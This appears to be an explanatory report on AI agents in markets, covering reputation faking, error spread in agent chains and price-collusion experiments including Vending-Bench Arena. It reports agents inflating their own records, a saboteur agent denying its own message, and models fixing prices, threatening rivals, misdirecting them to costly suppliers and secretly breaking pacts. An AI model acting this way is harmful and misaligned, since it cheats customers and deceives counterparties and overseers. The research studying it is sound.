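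The market's rules also affected bids and how much clients benefited. Publishing the winning prices lowered the average winning bid late in the simulation from 71% to 61% of the budget. Agents in AI-Work couldn't send messages, and they used the published prices to undercut each other, though visible prices can also help sellers collude. Paying for quality instead of a flat fee raised the average benefit to clients from 0.31 to 0.66 on the simulation's scale.

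Agents are easy to copy, so one agent can take many jobs at once. In a test with agents that acted at random, this concentrated the work among the best-rated ones. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets an equal share and approaches 1 when one agent gets everything, was 0.70 with a single type of job and 0.24 with 64 types. Chiu and colleagues tested models from 2025 on simplified tasks and left out disputes, manipulated ratings and collusion, so their results are better evidence about bidding than about whether agents would behave honestly in a labour market.

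### Vouching for another agent

An agent sponsors another when it gives that agent a budget, access or a recommendation and so lends it standing, even if it signs no guarantee. For example, if a shipping-data provider passes a job to a cheaper agent and delivers the result under its own name, the client is relying on the provider's reputation for work done by an agent the client doesn't know.

Suppose a sponsor advances $100 to another agent, earns $10 if the job succeeds and loses the $100 if it fails. The sponsor breaks even when the chance of failure is 1 in 11. If a failure also costs it $100 in future business because clients stop trusting it, it breaks even at 1 in 21, so it has to be more selective. But the threat of losing business works only if the sponsor wants to keep its identity. A sponsor that can sell its token, or drop it and register again, may not care what clients will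 think next month, and the principal who supplied the $100 still loses the money if the job fails.

Agents can also fake the reputation that makes them look safe to sponsor. Ten agents under one owner could each hire the other nine for a trivial task, producing 90 completed jobs and nine perfect ratings for every agent. The payments cancel out, so the owner loses only the fees. Escrow doesn't prevent this, because the agent that approves the work is part of the scheme.

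The reputation formula in AI-Work shows how little this might take. It is

R = (r + Wa)/(r + s + W)

where r adds up good results, s adds up bad ones, a is the starting reputation and W is how much weight the starting value gets. Old results fade, and in one set of simulations Chiu and colleagues multiplied them by 0.85 with each new result and set W to 1. Starting from a reputation of 0.5, an agent with those settings needs only six perfect ratings to reach 0.90. Under the scoring rule above, it can then ask for 97% of a client's budget and score as well as an honest newcomer that asks for 40%.

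AI-Work doesn't allow fake ratings, since the simulation itself scores the work. If fake ratings did get in, their effect would eventually fade. After six real jobs of middling quality (0.5 each), the reputation in this example falls from 0.90 to 0.62, but by then six clients have paid too much. A platform could give more weight to ratings from established agents, although a patient owner could build up the raters first. Payments that keep returning to the same few wallets would be suspicious, and a public ledger makes them easier to spot.

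### An agent as manager

Anthropic tested having one agent supervise another in the second phase of Project Vend, reported in December 2025. In the first phase, Claude ran a small shop in the company's office under the name Claudius and lost money, partly because it gave discounts too readily. Anthropic then added a manager, another Claude agent named Seymour Cash, which set goals for Claudius and approved or denied its requests to treat customers generously.

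After Seymour Cash arrived as manager, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which can cost a shop more than a discount does. Some mornings the staff found that the two agents had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". An employee also had to point out that a contract to buy onions at a price fixed in advance would break a 1958 American law.

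The shop did start to make money. Anthropic thought this might have happened in spite of the manager, Seymour Cash. The experiment can't show whether the manager helped, because Claudius also got a better model and better tools. Anthropic blamed much of the trouble on the models' training to be helpful, which made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. Seymour Cash had the same training, so it was poorly suited to correct that habit in Claudius.

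A manager agent is a better check on a worker agent when the two make different mistakes. Suppose the worker makes 10 bad decisions in every 200 cases. A manager that catches nine in ten of them misses one. If the manager shares the worker's blind spots and catches only two in ten, it misses eight. An owner who had tested this manager on the mistakes of a worker without those blind spots would expect it to miss only one.

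### Five handovers

Errors also build up when agents pass work along without checking it. Suppose a task goes through five handovers, and each has a 95% chance of passing on what the principal wanted without a harmful change. If the errors are independent, the chance that the request survives all five is

0.95^5 ≈ 0.77

so nearly one request in four goes wrong, although every agent in the chain looks reliable. To get the whole chain back up to 95%, each handover would have to be about 99% faithful. With ten handovers at 95%, only 60% of requests would survive.

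This assumes that nobody corrects an earlier mistake, which is too pessimistic if the fourth agent can see that the third one's instructions make no sense. It also assumes that the agents' mistakes are independent, which is doubtful because copies of one model share their training and tend to make the same mistakes.

Shared errors can make a single chain look better. If all five agents fail on the same 5% of requests, the other 95% succeed, because the failures overlap instead of adding up. But that 5% fails every time, for every company that uses the model, and asking another copy of the model to review the work won't help. Independent errors affect more requests in a long chain, but a reviewer is more likely to catch them.

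### Mistakes that agents inherit

Different models can still make the same mistake if they read the same faulty record. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes many cases from the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents from several companies share a chat and work on common goals. An agent there takes up to 40 actions, then saves selected information to a memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent summarises it and continues from the summary. These summaries tend to leave out doubt. A guess about a document becomes "I checked the document thoroughly", and an agent that reads this later has no reason to check the document again.

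In one project, the agents built a website to help people find out which benefits they could claim, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite rejection that was probably automatic. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that their tool was useful, and saved that interpretation to mention in future messages. By the end, they were telling people that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. The 95% calculation accounts for information lost at each step, but not for errors that grow as agents pass them on, as this one did.

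Agreement among agents can also be weaker evidence than it looks. Kozobarich recounts an experiment from the paper *Agents of Chaos* in which two agents correctly rejected an attempt to trick them. Each treated the other's agreement as confirmation, but it added no independent evidence because both had relied on the same sign of identity, which an attacker might have faked.

A correct accusation against an agent can fail even when there is evidence for it. During a game in the Village, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the public chat that it was the day's saboteur. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed, and another agent produced logs showing when the message was sent. But Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the chat, and some agents couldn't find the message. Opus apologised for spreading unverified information.

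Human corrections don't always work either. When a technical fault made one agent look suspicious in the same game, the others voted it out. A human administrator explained the fault the next day, but the agents let the vote stand, and one of them saved a note that the removed agent had been "falsely claiming platform issues". Any agent that later relied on the note would see the false accusation but not the administrator's correction.

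Kozobarich calls the Village a field site rather than a controlled experiment, so her cases show how errors spread but not how often. One remedy is to pass the original request and evidence along with every summary, so that the fifth agent can check what the first one saw. This only works if the fifth agent looks at them. The Village's agents can search its whole history and leave each other guides and lists of lessons learned, but they seldom consult these records and often relearn the same lessons.

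## Price collusion in controlled experiments

Agents that haggle badly or approve poor work cost their principals money, but a pricing agent can enrich its principal by overcharging customers. Two such agents can keep prices high without communicating. Economists have long known when this can work for human sellers, and several research groups have now tested language models as sellers. Most found high prices, but they disagree about whether these count as collusion and how easily they break down.

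### How patient the sellers must be

The reasoning for two sellers extends to any number. Suppose n equal sellers charge a high price and share a profit of P each round, so each earns P/n. A seller that undercuts the others takes all of P for one round, and after that nobody earns anything.

With δ as the discount factor (the value of next round's money relative to this round's), a seller that never undercuts earns

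P/n + δP/n + δ²P/n + … = (P/n)/(1 − δ)

while a seller that undercuts earns P once. The high price therefore holds if

(P/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ P, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5, and five need at least 0.8. Sellers must be more patient when there are more of them, because each gets a smaller share of P by cooperating but could still get all of P by undercutting.

This condition is easy to meet. If prices change daily, a discount factor of 0.8 means that sellers value tomorrow's profit a fifth less than today's, and real businesses are far more patient than that. By this condition alone, hundreds of sellers could collude. They usually don't, because they would have to settle on a price without talking, notice when someone undercuts it and expect the others to respond.

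Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use a more general version for two sellers:

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

Here D is what a seller earns in the round it undercuts, C is what it earns each round by cooperating, and N is what it earns each round after cooperation collapses. Setting D = P, C = P/n and N = 0 gives the same threshold as before.

The general version fits the market that most of these experiments use, in which the products differ a little and a seller that charges more keeps some of its customers. Each unit costs $1 to make, and seller i sells

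q = 100 × e^((2 − p)/0.25) / (1 + the sum of e^((2 − p)/0.25) over all sellers)

units per round, where p is the price (seller i's own price in the numerator). With two sellers, the competitive price is about $1.47. At that price neither can earn more by changing its price alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about $1.92. Each seller makes $22.30 per round at the competitive price and $33.80 at the monopoly price. If one cuts its price to $1.66 while the other stays at $1.92, it makes $41.20 for one round. The threshold is then (41.2 − 33.8)/(41.2 − 22.3), or about 0.39.

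A seller might also get away with a price cut. If its rival notices only a fraction ρ of cuts, the condition becomes

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N))

For two sellers of an identical product, the threshold simplifies to 1/(1 + ρ). If a rival notices only one price cut in four, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the same as for five sellers who notice every cut.

### Two sellers running on GPT-4

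In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simpler programs could learn to keep prices high in this market. They used Q-learning, in which a program tries out prices and keeps a table of how profitable each one is. But these programs needed long training and competitors could exploit them, so it wasn't clear that businesses would use them. Language models don't need training for each new market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two sellers its own GPT-4 agent and let the agents set prices for 300 rounds.

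Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written for itself in the previous round. It wasn't given the demand formula or told that its competitor was a program. The two agents could communicate only through their prices. Their instructions made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention collusion or retaliation.

Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. The first told the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The second suggested trying risky or aggressive prices to gather data, and mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices in the last 50 rounds were above the competitive level with both versions. They were much higher with the first version, sometimes above even the monopoly price, and total profits came close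 to the maximum. When asked, agents with the first version also said that lower prices sell more, so they weren't missing that information.

A shop owner could write either version without thinking about collusion, and wouldn't learn much by asking the model about it. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said it wouldn't.

To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues went through the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. They then went back to early rounds of finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the agent set its price again. This raised the price by about 4 cents on average, while sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by about the same amount. What an agent writes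 in its notes therefore affects what it charges, although the effect is small compared with the 45-cent gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper Chinese model. The cautious instructions again led to higher prices, but the effect was weaker. Prices were above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the cautious version and 29% with the other version, whose agents charged less than the competitive price on average. The GPT-4 finding that wording affects prices therefore held for the new model, but the finding that both versions lead to high prices did not.

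### Sellers that can talk

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) let seller agents send each other messages. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both name prices, and they trade when a buyer's bid is at least as high as a seller's asking price. Five buyer agents valued each lot of metal at $100, and five seller agents valued it at $80. Each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds, at the average of the matched bid and asking price. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, except in comparisons between models.

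| Sellers' situation | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from the CEO | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers that could send messages asked for higher prices, and their asking prices became more alike over time. An AI judge also found more signs of coordination in their reasoning. But they made less money, apparently because they sold less. Based on total profit divided by average profit per lot, they probably sold about 43 of a possible 150 lots, compared with about 79 for sellers without messages. The profit figures are uncertain, with a 95% interval of $385 to $919 for sellers without messages. Attempts to collude can fail if buyers refuse to pay, and the buyers in this experiment were agents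 that could hold out for a better price.

It is also hard to say which prices in this auction are too high. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90, the midpoint between the two valuations, as the competitive price. But with five identical buyers and five identical sellers, supply equals demand at any price between $80 and $100. A price of $90.52 could result from a cartel or from sellers bargaining slightly harder, so the agents' messages and reasoning are better evidence of collusion than the prices.

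The choice of model also seemed to matter. GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers and traded at a higher average price, $91.44 compared with $88.63. A mixed group of three GPT-4.1 and two Claude sellers traded at $89.37, less than GPT-4.1 sellers alone, with no apparent loss of profit. Its total profit of $638 was the highest of the three groups, but the uncertainty ranges for all three profits overlap.

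Prices rose most when the company's CEO sent the agents a message warning that management was tracking their average price and would decommission any agent that didn't keep healthy profit margins. As Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge, a seller could obey this by refusing to sell at low prices, without coordinating with anyone. In other sessions, the sellers knew that an overseer agent was reading their messages. If it found clear collusion, the sellers could then send no more than five characters at a time. Prices fell, although some sellers went on exchanging single symbols that looked like signals. With both the CEO's message and the overseer, prices were about as high as with the message alone.

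A forum post, *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, describes a more obvious agreement. The agents in its simulated auction had instructions to maximise profit and access to an optional chat channel. One seller wrote to another, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle". Fish and colleagues point out that agents in a simulated business run by the company Andon Labs also colluded once they could communicate. Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing up the market, as agents did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), where they chose how much of several products to make instead of setting prices.

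### More sellers, and different ones

Conditions are unusually good for collusion when two sellers have the same model, information and goals. Keppo and colleagues changed these conditions one at a time. Their agents ran on a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and most had instructions to use a discount factor of 0.95. Each experiment had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds. A run ended early if all the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 consecutive rounds.

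| Sellers | Discount factor needed in the simple model | Average rounds until the run ended | Average price | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 195 | $1.80 | $1.47 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 208 | $2.00 | $1.37 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 542 | $1.63 | $1.33 |
| 5 | 0.80 | none within 1,000 | $1.51 | $1.31 |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion takes longer to emerge with more sellers and doesn't emerge at all with five. On average, two sellers settled on a price after about 95 rounds and four after about 442, excluding the 100 rounds of stable prices that the reported averages include. Impatience doesn't explain why five sellers failed to collude, because all the agents had a discount factor of 0.95, well above the 0.80 that five sellers need in the simple model. The five seem to have had trouble settling on a price, and the agents' written reasoning became more defensive as the number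 of sellers grew.

The test for settling also gets harder to pass with more sellers, because it compares every pair. Two sellers make one pair, and five make ten. One erratic agent can therefore prevent a run from counting as settled even if everyone's prices are high.

Keppo and colleagues compare all their prices with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and report that five sellers ended up only 3% above it. But their demand formula gives a lower competitive price when there are more sellers, as the last column of the table shows. Four sellers charged 23% more than the competitive price for four, about the same markup as two sellers. The price for five sellers is the lowest that any of them charged in the final round, averaged over the runs, and even that is 15% above the competitive price for five. Adding sellers did weaken collusion in one sense. Three sellers charged exactly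 the monopoly price for three products, while the price for five sellers was only about a quarter of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

Differences between two sellers also lowered prices. Two patient agents charged 22% more than the competitive price. When Keppo and colleagues told one of them to care only about the current round, the markup fell to 10%. It fell to 7% when one agent couldn't see its rival's past prices, as expected if collusion depends on sellers noticing each other's price cuts. Prices didn't settle when a language model was paired with a Q-learning program, but they were still 8% above the competitive level if the program kept learning during the game.

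The size of the model made little difference to the final price. A 32-billion-parameter agent paired with a 14-billion-parameter agent took more than twice as long to settle on prices as two large agents did, but the pair still ended up 21% above the competitive price. The larger model kept its price fairly steady, and the smaller one gradually followed it. A market in which some sellers use cheaper models may therefore be no safer for customers.

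In one run that Keppo and colleagues describe, a patient agent charged about $1.65 and an impatient agent, which cared only about the current round, charged $1.60. The impatient agent's most profitable immediate response would have been about $1.55. The threat of punishment is a poor explanation for its higher price, because it had no reason to fear what its rival would do later. At least part of the high price in that run was probably a mistake.

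### Would anyone punish a price cut?

An agent might charge a high price because it expects its rival to punish a price cut, or because it misjudged demand, settled on a round number or never tried a lower price. Customers pay the same high price in each case, and Keppo and colleagues argue that the price harms them whatever the agent's reasoning.

Why sellers keep a price high affects how long it will last. If a rival would punish a price cut, even a very clever seller has no reason to make one, so the high price could survive better agents. But if the rival would do nothing, the first seller to try a lower price makes more money, and better agents might end the high price on their own.

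Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, count high prices as collusion only if the sellers enforce them. They test this by copying a market partway through a run and forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price for a single round. Both versions then continue with the same random draws, so any difference in the rival's prices between the two versions is its response to the cut. If both sellers charge $1.81 and one is forced down to $1.63, a rival that also drops to $1.63 has matched the whole cut.

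In this market, even a seller that only maximises its current profit lowers its price by 29% to 44% of a rival's cut, because its best price depends on what the rival charges. To detect punishment, Tran and Yu therefore look for a larger response than that and check whether the seller that cut its price lost money. The test works on Q-learning programs, which are known to punish. They responded to a forced cut with cuts 1.3 times as large, and the seller that had cut its price lost money.

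Tran and Yu tested nine language-model pricing agents that had no extra training or instructions to punish a rival's price cuts, and only GPT-5.2 punished them. It matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a seller maximising its current profit would have matched 37% of the cut. But only two of its eight runs reached cartel-like prices. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Other agents mentioned them in up to 16% of theirs without retaliating.

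These results weaken Fish and colleagues' argument that their GPT-4 agents rewarded and punished each other through prices. In their experiments, when one agent's price was 10 cents lower, the other's was about 1 cent lower in the next round with the cautious instructions, and about 0.2 cents lower with the other version. But Tran and Yu found a similar pattern (about 2 cents) in an agent instructed to care only about the current round, which had no reason to punish. Prices that move together are therefore not enough to show that agents are enforcing a cartel.

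In the experiment with the replaced notes, agents charged more after reading a note about avoiding price wars. This is stronger evidence, but it shows only that the fear of a price war can keep prices up, not that a rival would actually start one. Two agents could each avoid cutting prices because they expect a punishment that neither would carry out.

Tran and Yu produced almost exactly this situation by training Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the profit its choices bring. Some agents trained against a rival that always copied their last price. Others trained against a cheater that often undercut the monopoly price. Tran and Yu then paired each agent with a copy of itself:

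| Rival in training | Profit with a copy (competitive = 1) | Share of a 10% cut that the copy matched | Gain from the cut, in rounds of competitive profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the last price | 1.50 | 0% | +0.39 |
| Cheats | 1.49 | 100% | −0.18 |

Both pairs charged about twice their cost and earned about the same, so an investigator who looked only at prices and profits couldn't tell them apart. The agents trained against the copying rival had learned not to cut prices, but they never learned how to respond to a cut because that rival never cut its price first. The agents trained against the cheater had learned to match its prices, which happens to punish a copy that cheats.

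Even this enforcement was weak. Only four of the nine training runs against the cheater produced agents that enforced the high price against a 10% cut, and in further tests cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. No language model learned on its own to start the price war that would have stopped the cheater, because the agents hardly ever tried it. When agents trained against copies of themselves from the start, they ended up near the competitive price. Tran and Yu warn that these results do not show that deployed agents are safe. They trained small models, and a test that forces a price cut for only one round would not detect an agent that punishes only repeated cheating.

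### Is the tendency robust?

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Fish and colleagues count as collusion any high prices that learning algorithms produce without being designed to, while Tran and Yu require punishment. Collusion appears often under the broader definition in simulations with two sellers and instructions that stress long-run profit, but it is rare under the narrower one among the language models tested so far.

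The experiments also gave different results under less ideal conditions. Fish and colleagues still found high prices when they made demand random, gave one seller a better product or gave the two agents different instructions. They also found high prices with GPT-5.2, which reached cartel-like prices in only two of Tran and Yu's eight runs. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the average price in Tran and Yu's runs was also high, even higher than the monopoly price. But the average profit was only 14% above the competitive level, partly because sellers that charge too much lose customers, and this difference could be due to chance. Tran and Yu also stopped these runs after 100 rounds instead of 300, when prices in two of them were still falling.

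Results from a newer model don't clearly support the idea that differences between sellers protect customers. Keppo and colleagues repeated some of their experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs each. Two patient agents charged an average of $2.31, compared with $2.00 when one agent was impatient and $2.09 when one couldn't see its rival's prices. Keppo and colleagues see the same pattern as before, since differences lowered the price, but all three prices are above the monopoly price of $1.92. If both sellers charge $2.31, each earns only about 7% more than at the competitive price, while at $2.00 each earns almost as much as at the monopoly price. The difference in patience therefore brought the price closer to the one a cartel would choose.

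GPT-5-mini also set prices far too low. Two impatient agents charged about $1.05, barely more than the product cost to make, which would earn them about a tenth of the competitive profit. An agent seeking only immediate profit should have charged about $1.47. The model seems to have exaggerated whatever its instructions suggested, which would also help explain why small changes in wording have such large effects. Tran and Yu found another sign of poor judgement when they multiplied all the prices in the game by ten. That shouldn't affect how competitive the agents are, but it did in six of seven tests. The tests covered six open models, one of them both with and without reasoning.

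Better agents would make fewer of these mistakes, but prices wouldn't necessarily fall. Fish and colleagues cite research by Han, Huffman and Liu in which human managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills undercut their competitors more often and overestimated how much they would gain. GPT-5.2, the only untrained agent that punished without being told to, was also among the most capable models that Tran and Yu tested. This evidence comes from one model in eight runs, but it is a reason not to assume that collusion will disappear as agents improve.

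The simulated markets are also simpler than real ones. No new competitors enter, costs don't change, and a seller can usually see its rival's exact price. However, the use of identical agents may be more realistic than it seems. Fish and colleagues note that people can already share ready-made pricing assistants on OpenAI's GPT Store, so competing shops could end up with the same model and the same instructions.

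### Evidence from real markets

The best evidence that pricing software can raise prices in practice is still Assad and colleagues' finding that margins rose at German petrol stations. Keppo and colleagues add that margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted the software. If better demand prediction explained the rise, a station that adopted the software alone should also have benefited. The pattern fits collusion better, but it doesn't show what the programs would have done if one station had cut its price. The programs also weren't language models.

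Fish and colleagues also cite a study by Adams and colleagues, which found that firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than other firms. The adopting firms might have colluded, learned which customers would pay more, or been growing more profitable anyway, and the study doesn't show which.

The US Justice Department settled with RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents. According to Keppo and colleagues, the case was about pricing algorithms that used competitors' non-public information. Their experiment supports the concern, since prices fell when one agent couldn't see its rival's past prices. But landlords can share information through a common supplier, which the agents in these pricing experiments couldn't do, so the case doesn't show that separate agents would reach high prices on their own.

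Companies including Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have begun to use generative AI for pricing. In January 2026, Keppo and colleagues wrote that these systems were too new to have produced large-scale public data. An investigator also couldn't copy a real airline market and force one airline to cut its fares. Tran and Yu suggest building a replica of the market or comparing similar markets in which only one has a price cut, but they expect the results to be less precise.

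## Vending-Bench Arena: agreements, betrayals and dependent rivals

In most pricing experiments, a seller can only choose a price. Vending-Bench Arena, a contest that the San Francisco company Andon Labs runs for AI agents, also gives sellers email, money and goods to trade. They can make agreements in plain English, break them, and sell stock to their rivals. Andon Labs publishes extracts from the agents' private reasoning as well as their messages, so readers can sometimes see what an agent intended when it made a promise.

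### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-player version. An agent gets $500, a vending machine and one simulated year. It searches the internet for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. The machine costs $2 a day, and the game ends if the agent can't pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, others go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. The agent is told in its instructions that it will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance at the end of the year.

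In the Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They may trade and cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. Customers almost always buy the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), so a seller that charges slightly more than its rivals can lose most of its sales. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that the agents in the July 2026 contest knew their rivals were also AI agents. But each agent used a human name, so none of them knew which model it was dealing with. Agents can also report each other's unfair behaviour to the management.

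### Cartels from February to June

In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 competed against an older Claude model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It persuaded all three to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to Claude World, a site that summarised Andon Labs' results. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 also deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers, then denied it several simulated months later.

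Andon Labs found similar behaviour in two later Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Blockchain News reports in *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in April without such tactics, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pointed this out on X.

Claude Opus 4.8, which Andon Labs tested in May, still fixed prices, but less often. In one run it considered whether a rival might report it for collusion, decided that coordinating prices was a legitimate strategy in the simulation, accepted the rival's proposal and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It often threatened other sellers with a price war if they didn't keep to the agreed prices. It told one that it and its partner had "far deeper reserves" and that the other seller "would bleed out first". Tran and Yu's pricing agents couldn't send messages and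 rarely punished price cuts, but an agent with email can at least threaten to punish them.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five Arena runs from June in which Claude Fable 5 started every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, but GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. That gap is not conclusive, because a difference at least this large would turn up in about one comparison in ten if the two models were equally prone to collusion.

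Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to propose something and could explain part of the difference. But when Andon Labs adjusted for the total number of emails, Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was still more than double Opus 4.8's.

Early in one run, Fable 5 ruled out price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the run, while losing money in a price war, it considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Even if the early refusal was sincere, it didn't predict what the agent would consider once its profits fell.

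### A floor of $2.15

Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, competed in the July contest. According to a TechCrunch passage quoted in Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. It promised that all three would sell out at a profit within a couple of days. The others agreed, and GPT-5.6 Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14.

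Suppose there are 99 buyers a day and each chooses the cheapest bottle (the buyer numbers are illustrative, not from the contest). If all three sellers charge $2.15, each sells 33 bottles at a profit of 65 cents and earns $21.45. If one charges $2.14, it sells all 99 at a profit of 64 cents and earns $63.36, while the other two earn nothing. Undercutting by one cent therefore earns the defector an extra $41.91 on the first day.

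Whether this was a good idea depends on what the other two do from the second day on:

| Response of the other two | Defector's daily profit afterwards | Time until the first day's gain is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Keep charging $2.15 | $63.36 | Never |
| Match $2.14 | $21.12 | 127 days |
| Cut to $1.50, the cost of a bottle | At most $0 | 2 days |

Matching the new price, the obvious response, barely punishes the defector, who earns only 33 cents a day less than under the agreement. To make the price cut a mistake, the others have to start a price war, which also wipes out their own profits.

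Customers gain almost nothing from the betrayal in this example. Each saves one cent, for a total of 99 cents, and still pays 64 cents more than the bottle cost the seller. The betrayal mainly harms the two sellers that keep the agreement, because they stay at the agreed price, which is easy to undercut.

The example also assumes that one machine can serve everybody. If every machine was going to sell out, as GPT-5.6 Sol had promised, then cutting the price by a cent would only make the bottles sell faster, for a cent less each. Selling faster helps if the seller can refill the machine quickly. Undercutting is most profitable when sellers have plenty of stock and there are few buyers.

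### Eleven broken agreements

Price agreements are hard to sustain in a contest with a fixed end date. Nobody can punish a price cut on the last day, so a seller that cares only about money has no reason to keep its word then. If everyone expects the agreement to collapse on the last day, the threat of ending it does little to deter a price cut the day before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day.

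*Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir* (Miranda, 2026), a Spanish account of Andon Labs' July report, describes a game in which Opus 5 promised Kimi K3 that their pact would last all year. Opus 5 broke the pact 12 days later without telling Kimi K3, and admitted this after another week. In another game, it sent an email with the subject line "Let's stop the price war" (in translation) while planning further price cuts on its most profitable products.

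Opus 5 broke 11 agreements over the contest, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. These are counts rather than rates, and a model that makes more agreements has more to break. Miranda reports that Opus 5 turned down collusion on ethical grounds in the early rounds but always gave in eventually. It once suggested that the sellers divide up the product lines instead of fixing prices, and reasoned that this wouldn't be an anticompetitive agreement. But if one machine sells all the water and another all the soda, each seller can charge what it likes without any agreement on price.

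GPT-5.6 Sol, which had proposed the $2.15 floor, also repeatedly reported Opus 5 to management for offering deals that tied discounts to retail prices. So an agent that reports collusion may also take part in it. A complaint can be a way to weaken a competitor, and whoever receives it should probably check the accuser's messages too.

### Controlling what a rival can buy

A price agreement is fragile because any member can break it by changing its own price. An agent that supplies its rival can keep the rival's price up more reliably. In one run Andon Labs describes, Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. It wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain".

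Under this plan, Fable 5 might buy a bottle for $1.50 and sell it to the rival for $2.00 (the wholesale prices are invented). The rival would then lose money on any sale below $2.00, so it would have a reason to keep its price up even if it were willing to break a promise to do so. If it charges $2.15, it makes 15 cents a bottle and Fable 5 makes 50 cents. If the rival becomes a nuisance, Fable 5 can charge $1.99 in its own machine and still make 49 cents a bottle, and the rival can't match that price without losing money.

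Selling to a rival at a markup works only while the rival has nowhere better to buy, since an agent that can find its own supplier at $1.50 has no reason to pay $2.00. But deliveries in the simulation arrive late and suppliers go bankrupt, so even a competent agent may be short of stock for a while. When GPT-5.2 ran out in the February contest, Opus 4.6 took advantage. Futurism says that Opus 4.6 sold desperate competitors KitKats and Snickers at a considerable markup. Opus 4.6 also sent rivals to expensive suppliers, which makes this easier because a marked-up bottle looks cheap to a buyer who doesn't know the normal price.

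In its first messages as a wholesaler, Opus 5 offered discounts on bulk orders if the buyer kept to certain retail prices. For example, if the wholesale price were $2.00 a bottle, or $1.70 with the discount, a buyer charging the agreed $2.15 would make 45 cents a bottle with the discount and 15 cents without it. If the buyer charged less than agreed, the wholesaler could punish it by withdrawing the discount from the next order, which would cost the wholesaler much less than a price war.

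Opus 5 at least put its condition in the emails, where a reader could find it. Fable 5's plan didn't need a condition, because the wholesale price alone would have kept the rival's price up. Their messages could have looked like an ordinary supply deal. A competition authority that saw only the emails and invoices would have missed the clearest evidence of the plan's purpose, which was in Fable 5's private reasoning.

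It isn't clear that Fable 5 gained anything from planning this way. It finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena.

### Did collusion pay?

Opus 5's record balance of $11,182, which press reports emphasized, comes from Andon Labs' single-player version of the benchmark, where it had no rivals to collude with. Miranda presents the figure as a victory over the other two models, but in the Arena Opus 5 came second. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3.

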